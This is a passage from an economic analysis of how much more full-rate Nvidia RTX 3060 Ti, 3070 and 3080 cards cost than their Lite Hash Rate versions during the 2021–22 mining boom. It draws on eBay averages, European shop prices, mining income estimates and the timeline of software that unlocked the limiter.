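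If power use stays the same, a half-speed 3080 keeps 47% of its profit at Wilson's income figure, which lowers the LHR card's mining value from $831 to $784. At 5 cents per MH/s, the lowest rate The Cryptonomist gives for that summer, it keeps 43%, and the value falls to $709. If gamers pay $1,200, the premium stays at $461 in both cases, because miners would not have bought the LHR card anyway.

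Resale value matters more, but Wilson's equation leaves it out, as if the card were worthless after mining. *Valuation of Crypto-Currency Mining Operations* (2018) similarly assumes that a card has no mining value after 18 months and treats its purchase price as a running cost. But miners could sell their cards to gamers. In June 2021, TechSpot (2021) found several complete mining rigs for sale on eBay, where there had been none a few months earlier.

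If a miner expects to resell either version to a gamer for the same amount, part of the $1,661 pays for that resale value, and the limiter reduces only the rest. The next table keeps the gamer price at $1,200.

| Expected resale price | LHR card's value to a miner at 50% speed | Premium at 50% speed | LHR card's value to a miner at 70% speed | Premium at 70% speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $831 | $461 | $1,163 | $461 |
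| $400 | $1,031 | $461 | $1,283 | $378 |
| $800 | $1,231 | $431 | $1,403 | $258 |

The finding that a return to 70% speed would leave the premium unchanged therefore holds only if miners expected to resell a 3080 for less than about $124. Nobody knows what price they had in mind, but after the sell-off that followed the 2017–18 boom, few can have expected so little for a card with a list price of $699.

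Miners could also use an LHR card to mine other coins. In *LHR and Scalper Pricing*, forum user kaschenberg (2021) wrote that these returned at least 90% of what Ethereum did, which made the limiter "pointless". If miners in general could have counted on that, an LHR 3080 would have been worth $1,495 to them, and the premium for a full-rate card would have been only $166. This is one miner's account, and the August price gaps on eBay were much larger than 10%. TechSpot agreed that coins such as Raven and Ergo sometimes paid better than Ethereum on some cards, but said mining them became harder as more people switched.

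A further objection is that the equation ignores the owner's option to switch the card off. *Correct Cryptocurrency ASIC Pricing* (Yaish and Zohar, 2020) argues that buyers misprice ASICs, machines with chips designed for mining, when they look only at expected returns. An owner can choose each day whether to mine, so the machine works like a bundle of financial options, and a more volatile coin makes it more valuable. For a 3080 in summer 2021, the option to switch off was probably worth little. Even at 5 cents per MH/s, its income would have had to fall by more than 85% to drop below its power bill of 62 cents a day.

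### Lost output and the restriction itself

The premium formula measures only the mining income that an LHR card could not earn. Some buyers might also have paid to avoid the restriction itself. A gamer with no interest in mining, for example, might have disliked owning hardware that its maker had deliberately slowed, or worried that the limiter would someday interfere with something else. TechSpot saw no practical reason for gamers to pay more, because the LHR 3080 it tested performed the same in games as the full-rate card.

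These motives would lead to different prices. A premium paid to avoid losing mining output should rise and fall with mining income and disappear when that income ends, but a premium paid to avoid the restriction itself could continue even when the limiter no longer cost anyone money.

Lost output also limits the premium. Ignoring electricity, a card that keeps half its mining speed should cost at least half as much as the full-rate version. If it keeps 70%, the premium should be at most 30% of the full-rate price. In August the 3080's premium was about a fifth of the full-rate price, well below that limit. The 3060 Ti's was 32%, but the excess is only $25, which isn't meaningful when the prices are given only as "around $850" and "at least $1,250".

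A premium below the ceiling could still partly reflect dislike of the restriction. If an LHR 3080 sells for $461 less than a full-rate one, the whole gap could be lost mining income, or $400 could be lost income and $61 dislike. Telling these apart would require knowing exactly what miners expected to earn.

A gamer who bought a full-rate card may have planned to mine overnight or to sell the card to a miner later. In either case, the gamer was paying for mining output, so the purchase does not prove a dislike of the limiter.

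One poster in *30xx Series Founders Edition*, a thread on a British overclocking forum, thought an LHR card was a better choice when buying a second-hand 3080, partly because LHR cards had come out later. This is one person's view, but if enough buyers shared it, used LHR cards could sell for more than full-rate ones once mining income was gone.

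## May to early August 2021: the first prices of LHR and full-rate cards

LHR versions of the 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 began shipping in late May 2021. Over the next ten weeks, several reporters wrote that full-rate cards cost more, but hardly anyone published both prices for the same model. The earliest clear pairs of prices come from TechSpot's late-August survey. The earlier evidence consists of shop listings, anecdotes and indirect comparisons. It suggests that by mid-July a full-rate 3070 cost very roughly $70 to $180 more than an LHR one, but it doesn't support an estimate for the 3060 Ti or 3080.

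### Both versions in the same market

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Geizhals, a search engine that tracks shop prices in Austria, Germany, Poland and the UK. In June 2021, it listed about 100 LHR cards, 19 of them in stock, and more than a hundred full-rate cards were in stock, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU Stock Up Overseas As Crypto-Limited RTX Cards Arrive*. The LHR cards cost between €599 for a 3060 and €1,899 for a 3080 Ti, and the full-rate cards cost "about the same".

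LHR cards were therefore probably not selling at a huge discount. A smaller discount, such as €100 on each 3070, could easily have gone unnoticed because prices from the 3060 to the 3080 Ti spanned €1,300. The two groups also contained different models, since the 3080 Ti had no full-rate version and the 3090 had no LHR version.

Mujtaba (2021) wrote in *AMD & NVIDIA Graphics Card Prices Returning To Normal* that German shops still had plenty of full-rate cards that June and would keep charging more for them because miners wanted them. He gave no price for either version, so his account is anecdotal. It is consistent with the Geizhals listings if the premium was modest.

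A higher production cost for one version could also have caused a price gap, but board makers denied any such difference in cost. In July the Swiss shop Digitec blamed its prices on more expensive LHR chips. Three Asian board makers told igor'sLAB, a German hardware site, that this was false and that Nvidia charged them the same as before. Some LHR cards even went to distributors at a lower price, because the factories were targeting gamers again. The board makers had a reason to blame the shop, but they would have known what they paid.

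The same article reports that many of the cards still being delivered in July were full-rate. This gives some independent support to Tom and KarbinCry's anonymous sources, who had said that full-rate 3070s kept arriving in shops.

LHR cards nearly always had their own item numbers, so price trackers could in principle tell the two versions apart. PCPartPicker, an American price-comparison site, keeps separate graphs for the LHR and full-rate versions of the 3060 Ti, 3070 and 10 GB 3080, but each graph covers only the previous 18 months and no longer shows prices from 2021. StockX also gave LHR cards their own pages. StockX's *NVIDIA MSI GeForce RTX 3080 VENTUS 3X 10G OC LHR Graphics Card* gives a release date of 21 May 2021 and a retail price of $1,070, which is $371 above Nvidia's list price for a 3080, but it gives no price for the full-rate version.

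Individual reports from Asia show that people would pay high prices for LHR cards, even though miners had little use for them. Shilov reported in *Galax's GeForce RTX 3060 LHR Hits the Market for Nearly $1,000* that a South Korean shop was selling the revised 3060 for 1,080,000 won ($966) in late May, which the shop called a discount. In Tokyo, the chain Dospara said in June that the only new models arriving were LHR cards, and that prices were still soaring despite reasonable stock.

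The Korean price also shows why location matters. The revised 3060 blocked the leaked driver that unlocked earlier ones, so it should have been the cheaper of the two. A reader replied to Shilov that earlier 3060s regularly sold for under $900 on eBay, and the average there in early June was $874. The revised card's Korean price was $92 above that average, which more likely reflects general price differences between a Korean shop and an American auction site than a premium for the more restricted card.

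Some buyers could not show a preference through the price they paid. The board maker EVGA ran a "Step-Up" programme in which customers waited in a queue to trade in a recent card for a better one. On 30 June, jasonwdp10 (2021) wrote in *Unofficial 3080 Step Up Queue Thread* that EVGA had changed the order to an LHR 3080 and refused to change it back. Another user, Kelgra, did not see why this mattered to people who only wanted to play games. The exchange is anecdotal, but it shows that at least one buyer cared enough about the restriction to complain.

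### Why eBay averages hide the premium

Tom's Hardware published the most regular record of eBay prices. In its October 2021 update, it wrote that full-rate cards generally sold for more, but that it had not tried to separate the two versions because many listings did not indicate the type. Many sellers of older cards had bought them before the label "LHR" existed. Sellers of LHR cards had a reason to omit the label, since miners might skip listings that included it.

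The published average for a 3060 Ti, 3070 or 3080 is therefore a mixture:

average = (LHR share of sales × LHR price) + (full-rate share × full-rate price)

The average price of a model can fall just because more of the cards sold are LHR. Suppose full-rate 3080s sell for $1,800 and LHR ones for $1,450, which is roughly what TechSpot found in August. As the LHR share rises from zero to half, the average drops from $1,800 to $1,625, although neither price has changed. We can also use the average to estimate the LHR share. TechSpot's August average for the 3060 Ti was $952, with LHR cards at about $850 and full-rate cards at $1,250 or more, so about three-quarters of the cards sold must have been LHR.

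Average prices in early June suggested that the LHR versions might already be having an effect. Tom's Hardware found that the average price of the 3060 Ti had fallen 12.6% since the first half of May, that of the 3080 11.5% and that of the 3070 8.5%. These three models had just gained LHR versions. The price of the 3090, which Nvidia never limited, had fallen only 4.4%.

LHR cards probably didn't cause the difference, because they had been shipping for only a couple of weeks. If they sold for 30% less than full-rate cards, they would have had to make up more than a quarter of 3060 Ti sales to account for the extra 8 points. As late as 29 June, a poster in *AMD & NVIDIA Graphics Card Prices Returning To Normal* (2021), a thread on EVGA's forum, watched a used 3080 sell for $1,600 on eBay and wrote that LHR 3080s "aren't even really out there yet". The three models also gave miners the most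 speed for their money, so a fall in mining income would have lowered their prices the most.

Even if every listing had been labelled, prices were changing so fast that the two versions had to be compared at nearly the same time. igor'sLAB obtained price lists from brokers who traded new cards outside the usual distribution channels. In June, the brokers' price for one 3080, MSI's Suprim X, fell by €150 in one week. Comparing a full-rate price from one week with an LHR price from the next could have created or hidden a premium of that size.

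### Two indirect comparisons on eBay

Another approach is to compare a limited model with its nearest unlimited neighbour. The limited 3080 Ti ranked just below the 3090 in Nvidia's range, and the limited 3070 Ti just above the 3070. If buyers were paying for mining speed, the 3090's premium over the 3080 Ti should have been larger than list prices implied, and the 3070 Ti's premium over the 3070 should have been smaller.

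The figures below are differences between eBay averages. TechSpot counted only new cards, in the third week of each month.

| Date and source | 3090 minus 3080 Ti | 3070 Ti minus 3070 |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $300 | $100 |
| Early June, Tom's Hardware | $695 | $107 |
| Third week of June, TechSpot | $775 | $62 |
| Mid-July, Tom's Hardware | $597 | $33 |
| Third week of July, TechSpot | $694 | $10 |

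Both gaps moved in the direction expected if buyers preferred faster mining. In mid-July Tom's Hardware took them as evidence that mining was still the main reason people bought cards on eBay, noting that the 3090 was barely faster in games than the 3080 Ti but mined Ethereum nearly twice as fast. The two trackers drew on the same marketplace, so their agreement makes a calculation error less likely, but they are not independent tests.

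#### The 3090 and the 3080 Ti

The price gap between the 3090 and the 3080 Ti was $297 to $475 wider than their list prices would suggest. How much of that extra came from the limiter depends on how wide the gap would have been without it.

From January to mid-April 2021, the 3090 cost $786 to $839 more than the 3080 on eBay. Both cards mined at full speed, and the gap stayed close to the $800 difference in their list prices even though both prices had risen steeply. This supports using the $300 difference between the list prices of the 3090 and the 3080 Ti as a baseline. But in the third week of May, the gap between the 3090 and the 3080 in TechSpot's average prices was $1,027, more than $200 above the list-price difference. Hardly any LHR cards were on sale then, so the limiter did not cause the increase.

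A percentage comparison gives a much smaller effect. At list price the 3090 cost 25% more than the 3080 Ti, and on eBay it cost 30 to 36% more. If the shortage had raised both prices in proportion, the limiter would account for only $118 to $228 of the gap.

The other difficulty is that the 3090 has 24 GB of memory, twice as much as the 3080 Ti. The extra memory is useful for work such as 3D rendering, so some buyers would have paid more for the 3090 even if neither card could mine.

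Buyers who wanted the 3090's memory, rather than miners, may have set its price. In early June a 3080 cost about $20 per MH/s on eBay, while a 3090 cost about $25, assuming it was tuned to reach 121 MH/s. Miners who could get either card would have preferred the 3080. Wilson's test on StockX prices also found no significant link between the 3090's price and ether's that summer.

The 3080 Ti cost about $40 per MH/s at its limited speed. At the 3080's price per MH/s, its mining ability was worth less than $1,200, about half its selling price. Gamers and resellers probably set its price, along with buyers betting that software would soon defeat the limiter.

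Between Tom's Hardware's early-June and mid-July surveys, the price of the 3090 fell 17% and that of the 3080 Ti fell 18%. Mining income fell over the same period, and if miners had been supporting only the 3090's price, it should have dropped faster than the 3080 Ti's. The 3080 Ti's launch may have hidden such a difference. The card went on sale on 3 June, and early buyers probably pushed up its first prices, which would have made the early-June gap look too small. Sales of the 3090 on eBay were also 35% lower than a month before, so some of its usual buyers may have switched to the new card.

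The 3090's higher price is therefore weak evidence of a premium for full-rate cards. Mining speed probably explains some of the difference, but the memory and the choice of baseline could account for most of it.

#### The 3070 and the 3070 Ti

These two cards are a closer match, because both have 8 GB of memory and their list prices differ by only $100. The early-June figure is of little use because Tom's Hardware counted just 42 sales of the 3070 Ti, which had launched on 10 June. By mid-July it counted 174, along with 762 sales of the 3070.

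The gap gives an estimate of the premium. If gamers would pay $100 less for a 3070 than for a 3070 Ti, as the list prices imply, an LHR 3070 would have sold for about $996 in mid-July. The actual 3070 average was $1,063, so the premium was $67 if every 3070 in that average was full-rate.

Some of the cards sold were LHR cards, which lowered the average. Dividing the $67 by the full-rate share of sales corrects for this. TechSpot's July averages give a starting figure of $90 instead.

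| Share of 3070 sales that were LHR | Premium, Tom's Hardware, mid-July | Premium, TechSpot, third week of July |
|---|---|---|
| None | $67 | $90 |
| One quarter | $89 | $120 |
| One half | $134 | $180 |

The true share is unknown, but full-rate 3070s were reportedly still reaching shops in July, which makes the upper rows more plausible than the bottom one.

These estimates are 6 to 15% of the price of a full-rate 3070, far below the 50% of income that a miner would have lost. This fits the model in which gamers set the price of LHR cards. A miner would have valued a half-speed 3070 at a little over $500, but gamers were apparently paying nearly $1,000 for one.

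The mid-July estimate of $67 depends more on the assumption that gamers would pay $100 more for a 3070 Ti than for a 3070 than it does on the LHR share. Tom's Hardware and TechSpot both considered the 3070 Ti poor value at its list price. If gamers would pay only $50 more for it, the estimate drops to $17, before any correction for LHR cards. If the shortage had raised the difference in proportion to card prices, to 20% of the 3070's price, the estimate rises to $150. The mix of manufacturers could also shift an average by more than $33, since one maker's 3080s had earlier averaged $242 more than another's.

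### Prices in German shops

Prices at German shops allow the same comparisons in a second market. The hardware site 3DCenter regularly recorded the prices of new cards at several online shops. The next table lists each shop's cheapest offer for each model in the June survey, as Mujtaba reproduced it. It leaves out ProShop, whose prices were far higher than the other shops'.

| Shop | 3090 minus 3080 Ti | 3070 Ti minus 3070 |
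|---|---|---|
| List price | €350 | €100 |
| Alternate | €340 | €100 |
| Caseking | €524 | €108 |
| Mindfactory | €399 | €0 |
| Equippr | €520 | not available |
| Hardwarecamp24 | not available | −€50 |
| Notebooksbilliger | not available | €30 |

The 3070 Ti cost an average of €38 more than the 3070, close to the eBay result, while the list prices differed by €100. But two of the five shops priced the cards almost exactly €100 apart, and one charged less for the 3070 Ti, although it was newer and faster. The 3090 cost an average of €446 more than the 3080 Ti, which was €96 above the list-price difference. This excess was much smaller than on eBay. Miners and resellers may have had more influence on eBay, but four shops are too few to establish that.

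bit-tech's *Graphics cards hit lowest prices since Feb (German retail data)* (2021) gives 3DCenter's early July figures as 91% above list price for the 3060 Ti and 34% for the 3070 Ti, or about €800 and €830. The hash-limited 3070 Ti was two steps higher in Nvidia's range and had a list price €200 higher, but it cost only about €30 more.

Mining speed is one explanation, since a full-rate 3060 Ti mined about 50% faster than a limited 3070 Ti. Scarcity is another. 3DCenter gave the 3060 Ti one star out of five for availability in June, and Wccftech still described it as hard to find in mid-July. Wccftech also called it the last full-rate model on the market, so the two explanations overlap.

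#### The 3DCenter index

3DCenter also published an index of card prices as a percentage of list price. HWCooling's *Graphics cards are rapidly becoming cheaper* reports that the index reached 304% for GeForce cards in May and that the average had fallen to 153% by early July. The fall coincided with the arrival of LHR cards, but the timing alone doesn't show that the limiter caused it.

The 304% was a brief spike, and HWCooling gives 238% as the more typical peak that spring. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 Series Pricing Reaches 3x MSRP in Europe* reports that a 3080 with a list price of €719 cost €2,999 during the spike.

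Part of the later fall in 3DCenter's GeForce index came from the addition of two models. The index is a simple average of the published surcharges, which match the cheapest offer for each model. In June 3DCenter added the 3070 Ti at 62% above list price and the 3080 Ti at 38% above, and the index stood at 191% of list price. The five older models alone averaged 208%, down 25 points from 233% on 30 May, and the two new cards lowered the index by another 17 points.

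AMD's Radeon cards, which had no limiter, rose from 174% to 181% between the same two surveys, so the June fall in GeForce prices had a cause specific to Nvidia. HWCooling suggests that the limiter might have sent some miners to AMD, but it also considers that Nvidia may have increased production faster.

The switch to LHR chips itself affected supply. KitGuru explains that Nvidia shipped no chips for a time in May while it changed production, so orders piled up. Prices then fell when LHR cards started to arrive. On this account, introducing the limiter caused the price spike and part of the drop, even if no buyer cared about mining speed.

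According to igor'sLAB, board makers said that deliveries from Nvidia were very poor in June and had barely improved by the second week of July. They blamed Samsung, which made the chips. Brokers' prices were rising again. Shop prices were falling, possibly because shops were selling cards that had left the factory weeks earlier, but falling prices during a shortage are also a sign of weaker demand.

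### Ether's fall and China's mining ban

Demand from miners was weaker. Ether fell from about $3,500 at the time of TechSpot's May survey to $2,300 in June and $1,800 in July. Transaction fees dropped by more than half in the first month. A 3090's daily mining income before electricity fell from $12–14 to about $7, and mining profits across all cards dropped another 13% by July. Full mining speed therefore lost more than half its value around the time Nvidia introduced its LHR cards.

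Cards that Nvidia's new policy did not affect show how much of the price fall would have happened anyway. The next table uses TechSpot's average eBay prices for the third weeks of May and July. The two marked cards are second-hand.

| Card | Ethereum mining | May | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | LHR version from late May | $2,601 | $1,623 | −38% |
| RTX 3060 Ti | LHR version from late May | $1,617 | $1,012 | −37% |
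| RTX 3070 | LHR version from late May | $1,660 | $1,075 | −35% |
| RX 5700 XT (used) | Never limited | $1,184 | $762 | −36% |
| RTX 3090 | Never limited | $3,628 | $2,599 | −28% |
| RTX 3060 | Limited since launch | $977 | $723 | −26% |
| GTX 1650 (used) | Of little use to miners | $299 | $248 | −17% |

The best comparison is the RX 5700 XT, an older AMD card that mined far better than its gaming performance would suggest. It never had a limiter, yet its price fell as much as those of the three models that got LHR versions. Prices of the related RX 5700 and 5600 XT fell somewhat less (31% and 28%). LHR cards therefore had at most a modest effect on average eBay prices by July, either because the premium was still small or because few of the cards sold were LHR.

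As the GTX 1650's fall suggests, better supply must also account for some of the drop in the other cards' prices.

China's crackdown on cryptocurrency mining affected both the demand for full-rate cards and their supply. HWCooling reports that as Chinese miners shut down, Ethereum's network hash rate fell from an average of about 611 TH/s in June to around 500 TH/s by 5 July. Miners who closed for good could sell their cards, nearly all of which would have been full-rate because Nvidia had sold few others worth mining with. A large number of used full-rate cards on the market would have narrowed the premium by making them less scarce.

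The closures left the remaining miners with 18% less competition, so each of their cards earned about 22% more ether. This made full mining speed more valuable outside China and offset part of the fall in ether's price.

igor'sLAB reported that the price of a 3060 in China fell from well over $1,000 in May to about $700 after the partial ban. The site attributed the drop to the ban, but the same model's average eBay price also fell, from $977 in May to $723 in July. The ban may have lowered prices worldwide, or the fall in ether's price may have caused most of the drop in both places. The revised limiter on new 3060s is another possible cause.

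By early August, German prices had settled at 40 to 45% above list price. Wccftech reported that distributors and shops were holding a large stock of full-rate cards, which they planned to release at "exorbitant prices" in the next cryptocurrency boom. If so, they thought the premium they could get that month was too small to sell at.

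## August 2021 to May 2022: mining software restores the lost speed

In August 2021 two changes affected anyone holding back full-rate cards for a better price. Ether rose from a little under $2,000 to more than $3,000, which made mining speed more valuable. New software raised LHR cards from about 50% to about 70% of full speed, which reduced the advantage of full-rate cards and, by itself, should have narrowed their premium. Direct price comparisons suggest that the premium shrank between August and the following spring, but the gap between the 3090 and the 3080 Ti kept widening until November.

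### When each unlock arrived

| Date | Software | Cards | Share of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | NBMiner | Most LHR cards | up to 70% |
| October 2021 | T-Rex | Most LHR cards | about 70%, plus income from a second coin |
| January 2022 | Various | Most LHR cards | 70–75% |
| 7 May 2022 | NiceHash QuickMiner | All except the 3050 and 3080 12 GB | 100% |
| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash QuickMiner | 3050 and 3080 12 GB | about 90% |

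The August and October dates come from ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining* (2021). Actual speeds were close to the advertised ones. In March 2022, Tom's Hardware's *GPU Prices Dropped Another 9% in the First Half of March* listed the LHR 3080 at 66 MH/s and the full-rate version at 95. It listed the LHR 3070 at 43 MH/s and the full-rate version at 61, and the two versions of the 3060 Ti at 42 and 61. The LHR 3080 Ti did slightly worse, at 77 MH/s out of a possible 120.

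Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports that a program advertised in February 2022 as a complete unlocker was fake and contained malware. The price of the 3080 Ti, which would have gained from a real unlock, fell 8% that month.

The real unlock came from NiceHash on Saturday 7 May 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). NiceHash had already released a partial unlock, as TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* notes. Tom's Hardware tested the new version and got 108 to 110 MH/s from a 3080 Ti, up from 77 MH/s. Its 3080 12 GB stayed at about 65 MH/s. The software ran only on Windows at first, so miners using Linux had to wait.

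Twelve days later, NiceHash restored 90% of the speed of the two cards that had been left out, according to AleksandarK in *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs*.

### Direct prices in August 2021

TechSpot's late-August survey offers the best direct comparison. A full-rate 3060 Ti cost about 47% more than an LHR one (at least $1,250 against $850) and mined about 43% faster, even after mining software restored the LHR card to 70% of full speed. Both versions cost a miner roughly $20 per MH/s. A full-rate 3080 cost only 20 to 29% more than an LHR one ($1,800 against $1,400 to $1,500) and was also 43% faster, so it was the better buy for a miner who could find one near $1,800.

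In August 2021, the average price of a 3060 Ti fell 6%, while the 3070's rose 14%. TechSpot attributed the fall to the arrival of LHR cards. Most 3060 Ti and 3080 cards on sale were LHR by then, but sellers still had many full-rate 3070s. If neither version of the 3060 Ti changed in price, the lower average would mean that the LHR version's share of sales rose from about 60% in July to 75% in August.

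In its next survey, TechSpot (2021) found that the 3060 Ti's price had dropped another 9%, to $866. That was very close to August's LHR price, so nearly all the new 3060 Tis sold on eBay were probably LHR cards by then.

In September, kraade wrote in the same EVGA forum thread as kaschenberg and crazyjohnny that old, used 3080s "can bring 600 more" than a new LHR card. This is well above TechSpot's gap, and "can" suggests a good sale rather than a typical one. Still, the figure is not absurd, because $600 on top of an LHR price of $1,450 is a 41% premium, just under the 43% advantage in speed. Also in September, crazyjohnny reported often seeing the 3080 priced above the faster 3080 Ti in Romania, and the 3070 above the 3070 Ti.

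### The gap between neighbouring models

There are hardly any paired prices for the months after August, so this section relies on indirect comparisons. The next table uses eBay averages from Tom's Hardware, beginning with its mid-August survey.

| Period | 3090 minus 3080 Ti | 3090 price above 3080 Ti | 3070 minus 3070 Ti |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $300 | 25% | −$100 |
| 10–24 August 2021 | $735 | 40% | $64 |
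| 25 August–8 September | $740 | 39% | $37 |
| 9–23 September | $933 | 51% | $39 |
| October | $908 | 50% | $20 |
| November | $1,041 | 55% | −$8 |
| December | $926 | 46% | −$65 |
| January 2022 | $735 | 39% | −$93 |
| February | $620 | 36% | −$13 |
| March | $580 | 38% | −$22 |
| April | $479 | 37% | −$2 |
| May | $304 | 27% | −$69 |

The 3070 cost less than the 3070 Ti in July but more by mid-August. The price difference then shrank through the autumn, even as mining became more profitable.

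The most likely reason is that LHR cards were replacing full-rate ones among the 3070s on sale, which lowered the model's average price. After that, the comparison is of little use for measuring the premium. Between January and February, for example, the gap narrowed by $80, mainly because the 3070 Ti fell 15% in a month, according to Tom's Hardware, while the 3070 fell 9%.

The 3090 and 3080 Ti don't have this problem, because each came in only one version. The 3090's extra memory still affects the price gap between them, but that memory didn't change from month to month, so changes in the gap are more informative than its size.

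### Why the gap grew after a partial unlock

The unlock reduced the 3090's lead over the 3080 Ti from roughly 63 MH/s to 43. If mining demand had determined both cards' prices, the price gap should have narrowed unless mining income per MH/s rose by more than about 45%.

The next table shows estimates of that income, before fees and electricity, based on block rewards of about 13,300 ether a day. The hash rates come from monthly increases reported by TechSpot and from a Tom's Hardware report that the network's hash rate in mid-October was 15% above its May peak.

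| Date | Price of ether | Network hash rate | Income per MH/s per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late August | $3,200 | about 615 TH/s | 6.9 cents |
| Late September | just under $3,000 | about 695 TH/s | 5.7 cents |
| Mid-October | $3,845 | about 740 TH/s | 6.9 cents |
| 10 November | $4,850 | at least 740 TH/s | at most 8.7 cents |

Tom's Hardware reported that a 3070 or 3060 Ti could earn about $3.50 a day after electricity in late September, which is also 5.7 cents per MH/s, so the estimate is about right.

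The gap grew by $193 between the Tom's Hardware surveys at the start and middle of September, while income per MH/s was falling. Ether's price therefore does not explain the jump if card prices responded to it immediately.

Mining explains card prices better if they followed profits with a delay. Tom's Hardware wrote that card prices generally lag changes in coin prices by at least a month or two. Ether and mining profits had both risen by late August, so a September rise in the price of fast mining cards would roughly fit that delay. In TechSpot's September survey, three cards without a limiter rose in price, the 3090 by 10%, AMD's RX 6700 XT by 11% and its RX 5700 XT by 8%, while the 3060 Ti fell 9%. Mining can't explain all of the increases, because the GTX 1650, which miners did not want, also rose 6%.

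Higher income from mining ether could easily explain the price gap's November peak. Between late September and 10 November, daily income from the 3090's extra 43 MH/s rose from about $2.45 to at most $3.74. A miner who expected nine months of income would have paid up to $350 more for that speed, but the gap grew by only $108 between mid-September and November. Buyers apparently didn't expect income to stay that high, and Ethereum's planned switch away from mining gave them good reason.

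The 3090's price rose because of ether, but the 3080 Ti's didn't rise with it because gamers were setting its price. For example, a card might be worth $1,800 to a miner at full speed and $1,260 at 70%, while gamers will pay $1,450 for the LHR version. Gamers outbid miners for the LHR card, so the premium is $350 with or without the partial unlock. If mining values then rise 10%, the full-speed card goes to $1,980, but the LHR card is worth only $1,386 to a miner and stays at $1,450. The premium grows by about half, to $530.

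Mining software raised the 3080 Ti's speed by about a third, from 58 to 77 MH/s, but the card's average eBay price hardly moved. It was $1,832 in mid-August, then $1,880, then $1,817, and $1,829 in October. TechSpot's August price for a full-rate 3080 works out to $19 per MH/s. At that rate, 77 MH/s was worth about $1,460, which was $370 less than the 3080 Ti cost, so miners had little reason to buy one even after the unlock.

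The 3060 Ti may have been different. Its two versions already cost miners about the same per MH/s in August. In November its average price rose 10%, according to both Tom's Hardware and TechSpot, compared with 3 to 4% for the 3080, 3080 Ti and 3070. If miners were buying LHR 3060 Tis, the partial unlock would have raised the price of those cards and narrowed the premium. But the number sold on eBay also fell 43% that month, so scarcity could have had the same effect. That explanation looks less convincing in December, when Tom's Hardware counted 29% more sales and the price held at $1,007.

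### The premium from November to March

Tom's Hardware gave the only direct estimate for late 2021, writing in its November update that full-rate versions of the 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti tended to cost about 10 to 20% more than LHR versions. It had not separated the two versions in its data, so this is an informed impression rather than a measurement. On a $1,600 LHR 3080, the premium would be $160 to $320, a little less than in August. For the 3060 Ti, it would be a large drop from 47%. In October, TechSpot had described an even smaller gap, telling gamers that LHR cards were "at times" slightly cheaper.

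Comparing the two sites' averages gives a rough check on whether full-rate cards sold at a premium. TechSpot counted only new cards, while Tom's Hardware mentions no such filter. Full-rate cards were older and more likely to be second-hand, so they should have made up more of Tom's Hardware's sales. A premium would therefore raise Tom's Hardware's averages for the three models that came in both versions, but not for the 3090, 3080 Ti and 3070 Ti. The table shows how far TechSpot's averages were above or below Tom's Hardware's. TechSpot's December figures are from TechSpot (2021), and its 2022 figures are from TechSpot (2022).

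| Month | Models with one version | Models with both versions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | +1% | 0% | 1 |
| September | +3% | −3% | 6 |
| October | +2% | −5% | 7 |
| November | +3% | −5% | 8 |
| December | 0% | −5% | 5 |
| January | +2% | +1% | 2 |
| February | +7% | +3% | 4 |
| March | +6% | +6% | 0 |

This comparison is indirect and doesn't give the size of the premium on its own. A difference of 8 points would imply a premium of 16% if the full-rate share were 50 points higher in Tom's Hardware's sample, and a larger premium if the shares were closer. August's figure is low despite that month's large premium, probably because new stock still included many full-rate cards. The averages also cover different periods, one week for TechSpot and four weeks for Tom's Hardware's monthly figures.

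The decline after November is harder to dismiss. Sales of new cards on eBay had collapsed by March and miners were selling their old ones, so the two samples should have become less alike. Yet the difference disappeared, and the simplest explanation is that full-rate cards no longer cost much more than Lite Hash Rate cards.

Anecdotal evidence from the hardware site HardForum also suggests this. A user named legcramp reported a $100 gap on the 3060 Ti ($800 versus $900) and no gap on the 3080. Someone in the exchange remarked that LHR and full-rate cards were "basically the same price now". The linked StockX pages are for one card made by EVGA and another made by Nvidia, so the $100 gap may partly reflect the manufacturer.

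The post is undated, but its prices place it in about March 2022, so the exchange almost certainly took place before the full unlock in May. The post says full-rate cards had fallen about 30% in price since the end of the previous year. Between December and March, average eBay prices fell 28% for the 3080 and the 3090, and 27% for the 3070. TechSpot's March average for a new 3060 Ti was $808.

Mining income had fallen sharply by then. At the start of January, a 3090 earned less than $6 a day, or about 5 cents per MH/s. By early February, according to Tom's Hardware, it earned less than $4 a day and a 60 MH/s card earned less than $2. Either card therefore earned at most 3.3 cents per MH/s.

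Mid-March prices show that miners would have added little to what gamers paid. The table divides each card's average eBay price, as reported by Tom's Hardware, by its mining speed. For the three models with two versions, it uses the same average price for both.

| Card | Average price | Price per MH/s at full rate | Price per MH/s with the limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RX 5700 XT | $627 | $11.60 | no limiter |
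| RTX 3060 Ti | $781 | $12.80 | $18.60 |
| RTX 3080 | $1,323 | $13.90 | $20.00 |
| RTX 3070 | $887 | $14.50 | $20.60 |
| RTX 3090 | $2,126 | $17.70 | no limiter |
| RTX 3080 Ti | $1,579 | no full-rate version | $20.50 |

LHR cards were poor value for mining, so gamers must have been setting their prices. Full-rate cards at the same prices were no longer a bargain for miners either, because an older AMD card cost less per unit of hash rate. Of the three models sold in both versions, the 3060 Ti cost the least per unit of full hash rate and was the most likely to keep a small premium, which legcramp still saw.

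### Did the limiter deter miners?

In January 2022, PCMag interviewed miners who had bought LHR cards despite the limiter. Notebookcheck's *Crypto miners reveal Nvidia's LHR solution to get GeForce RTX 30 series* quotes one who called the limiter pointless, one who bought LHR cards because scalpers had taken everything else, and one who mined with about 20 of them. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate Limiter Is Pointless, Cryptocurrency Miners Say* mentions a miner, Teeter, whose roughly 95 graphics cards included some LHR models. NiceHash told PCMag that the limiter "did not discourage miners at all".

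The interviews show that some miners bought LHR cards, which made sense during a shortage. A limited 3080 at 66 MH/s was faster than any full-rate card below it in Nvidia's range. But owners of LHR cards are a poor sample for estimating how many miners avoided them, and NiceHash earned its money from mining.

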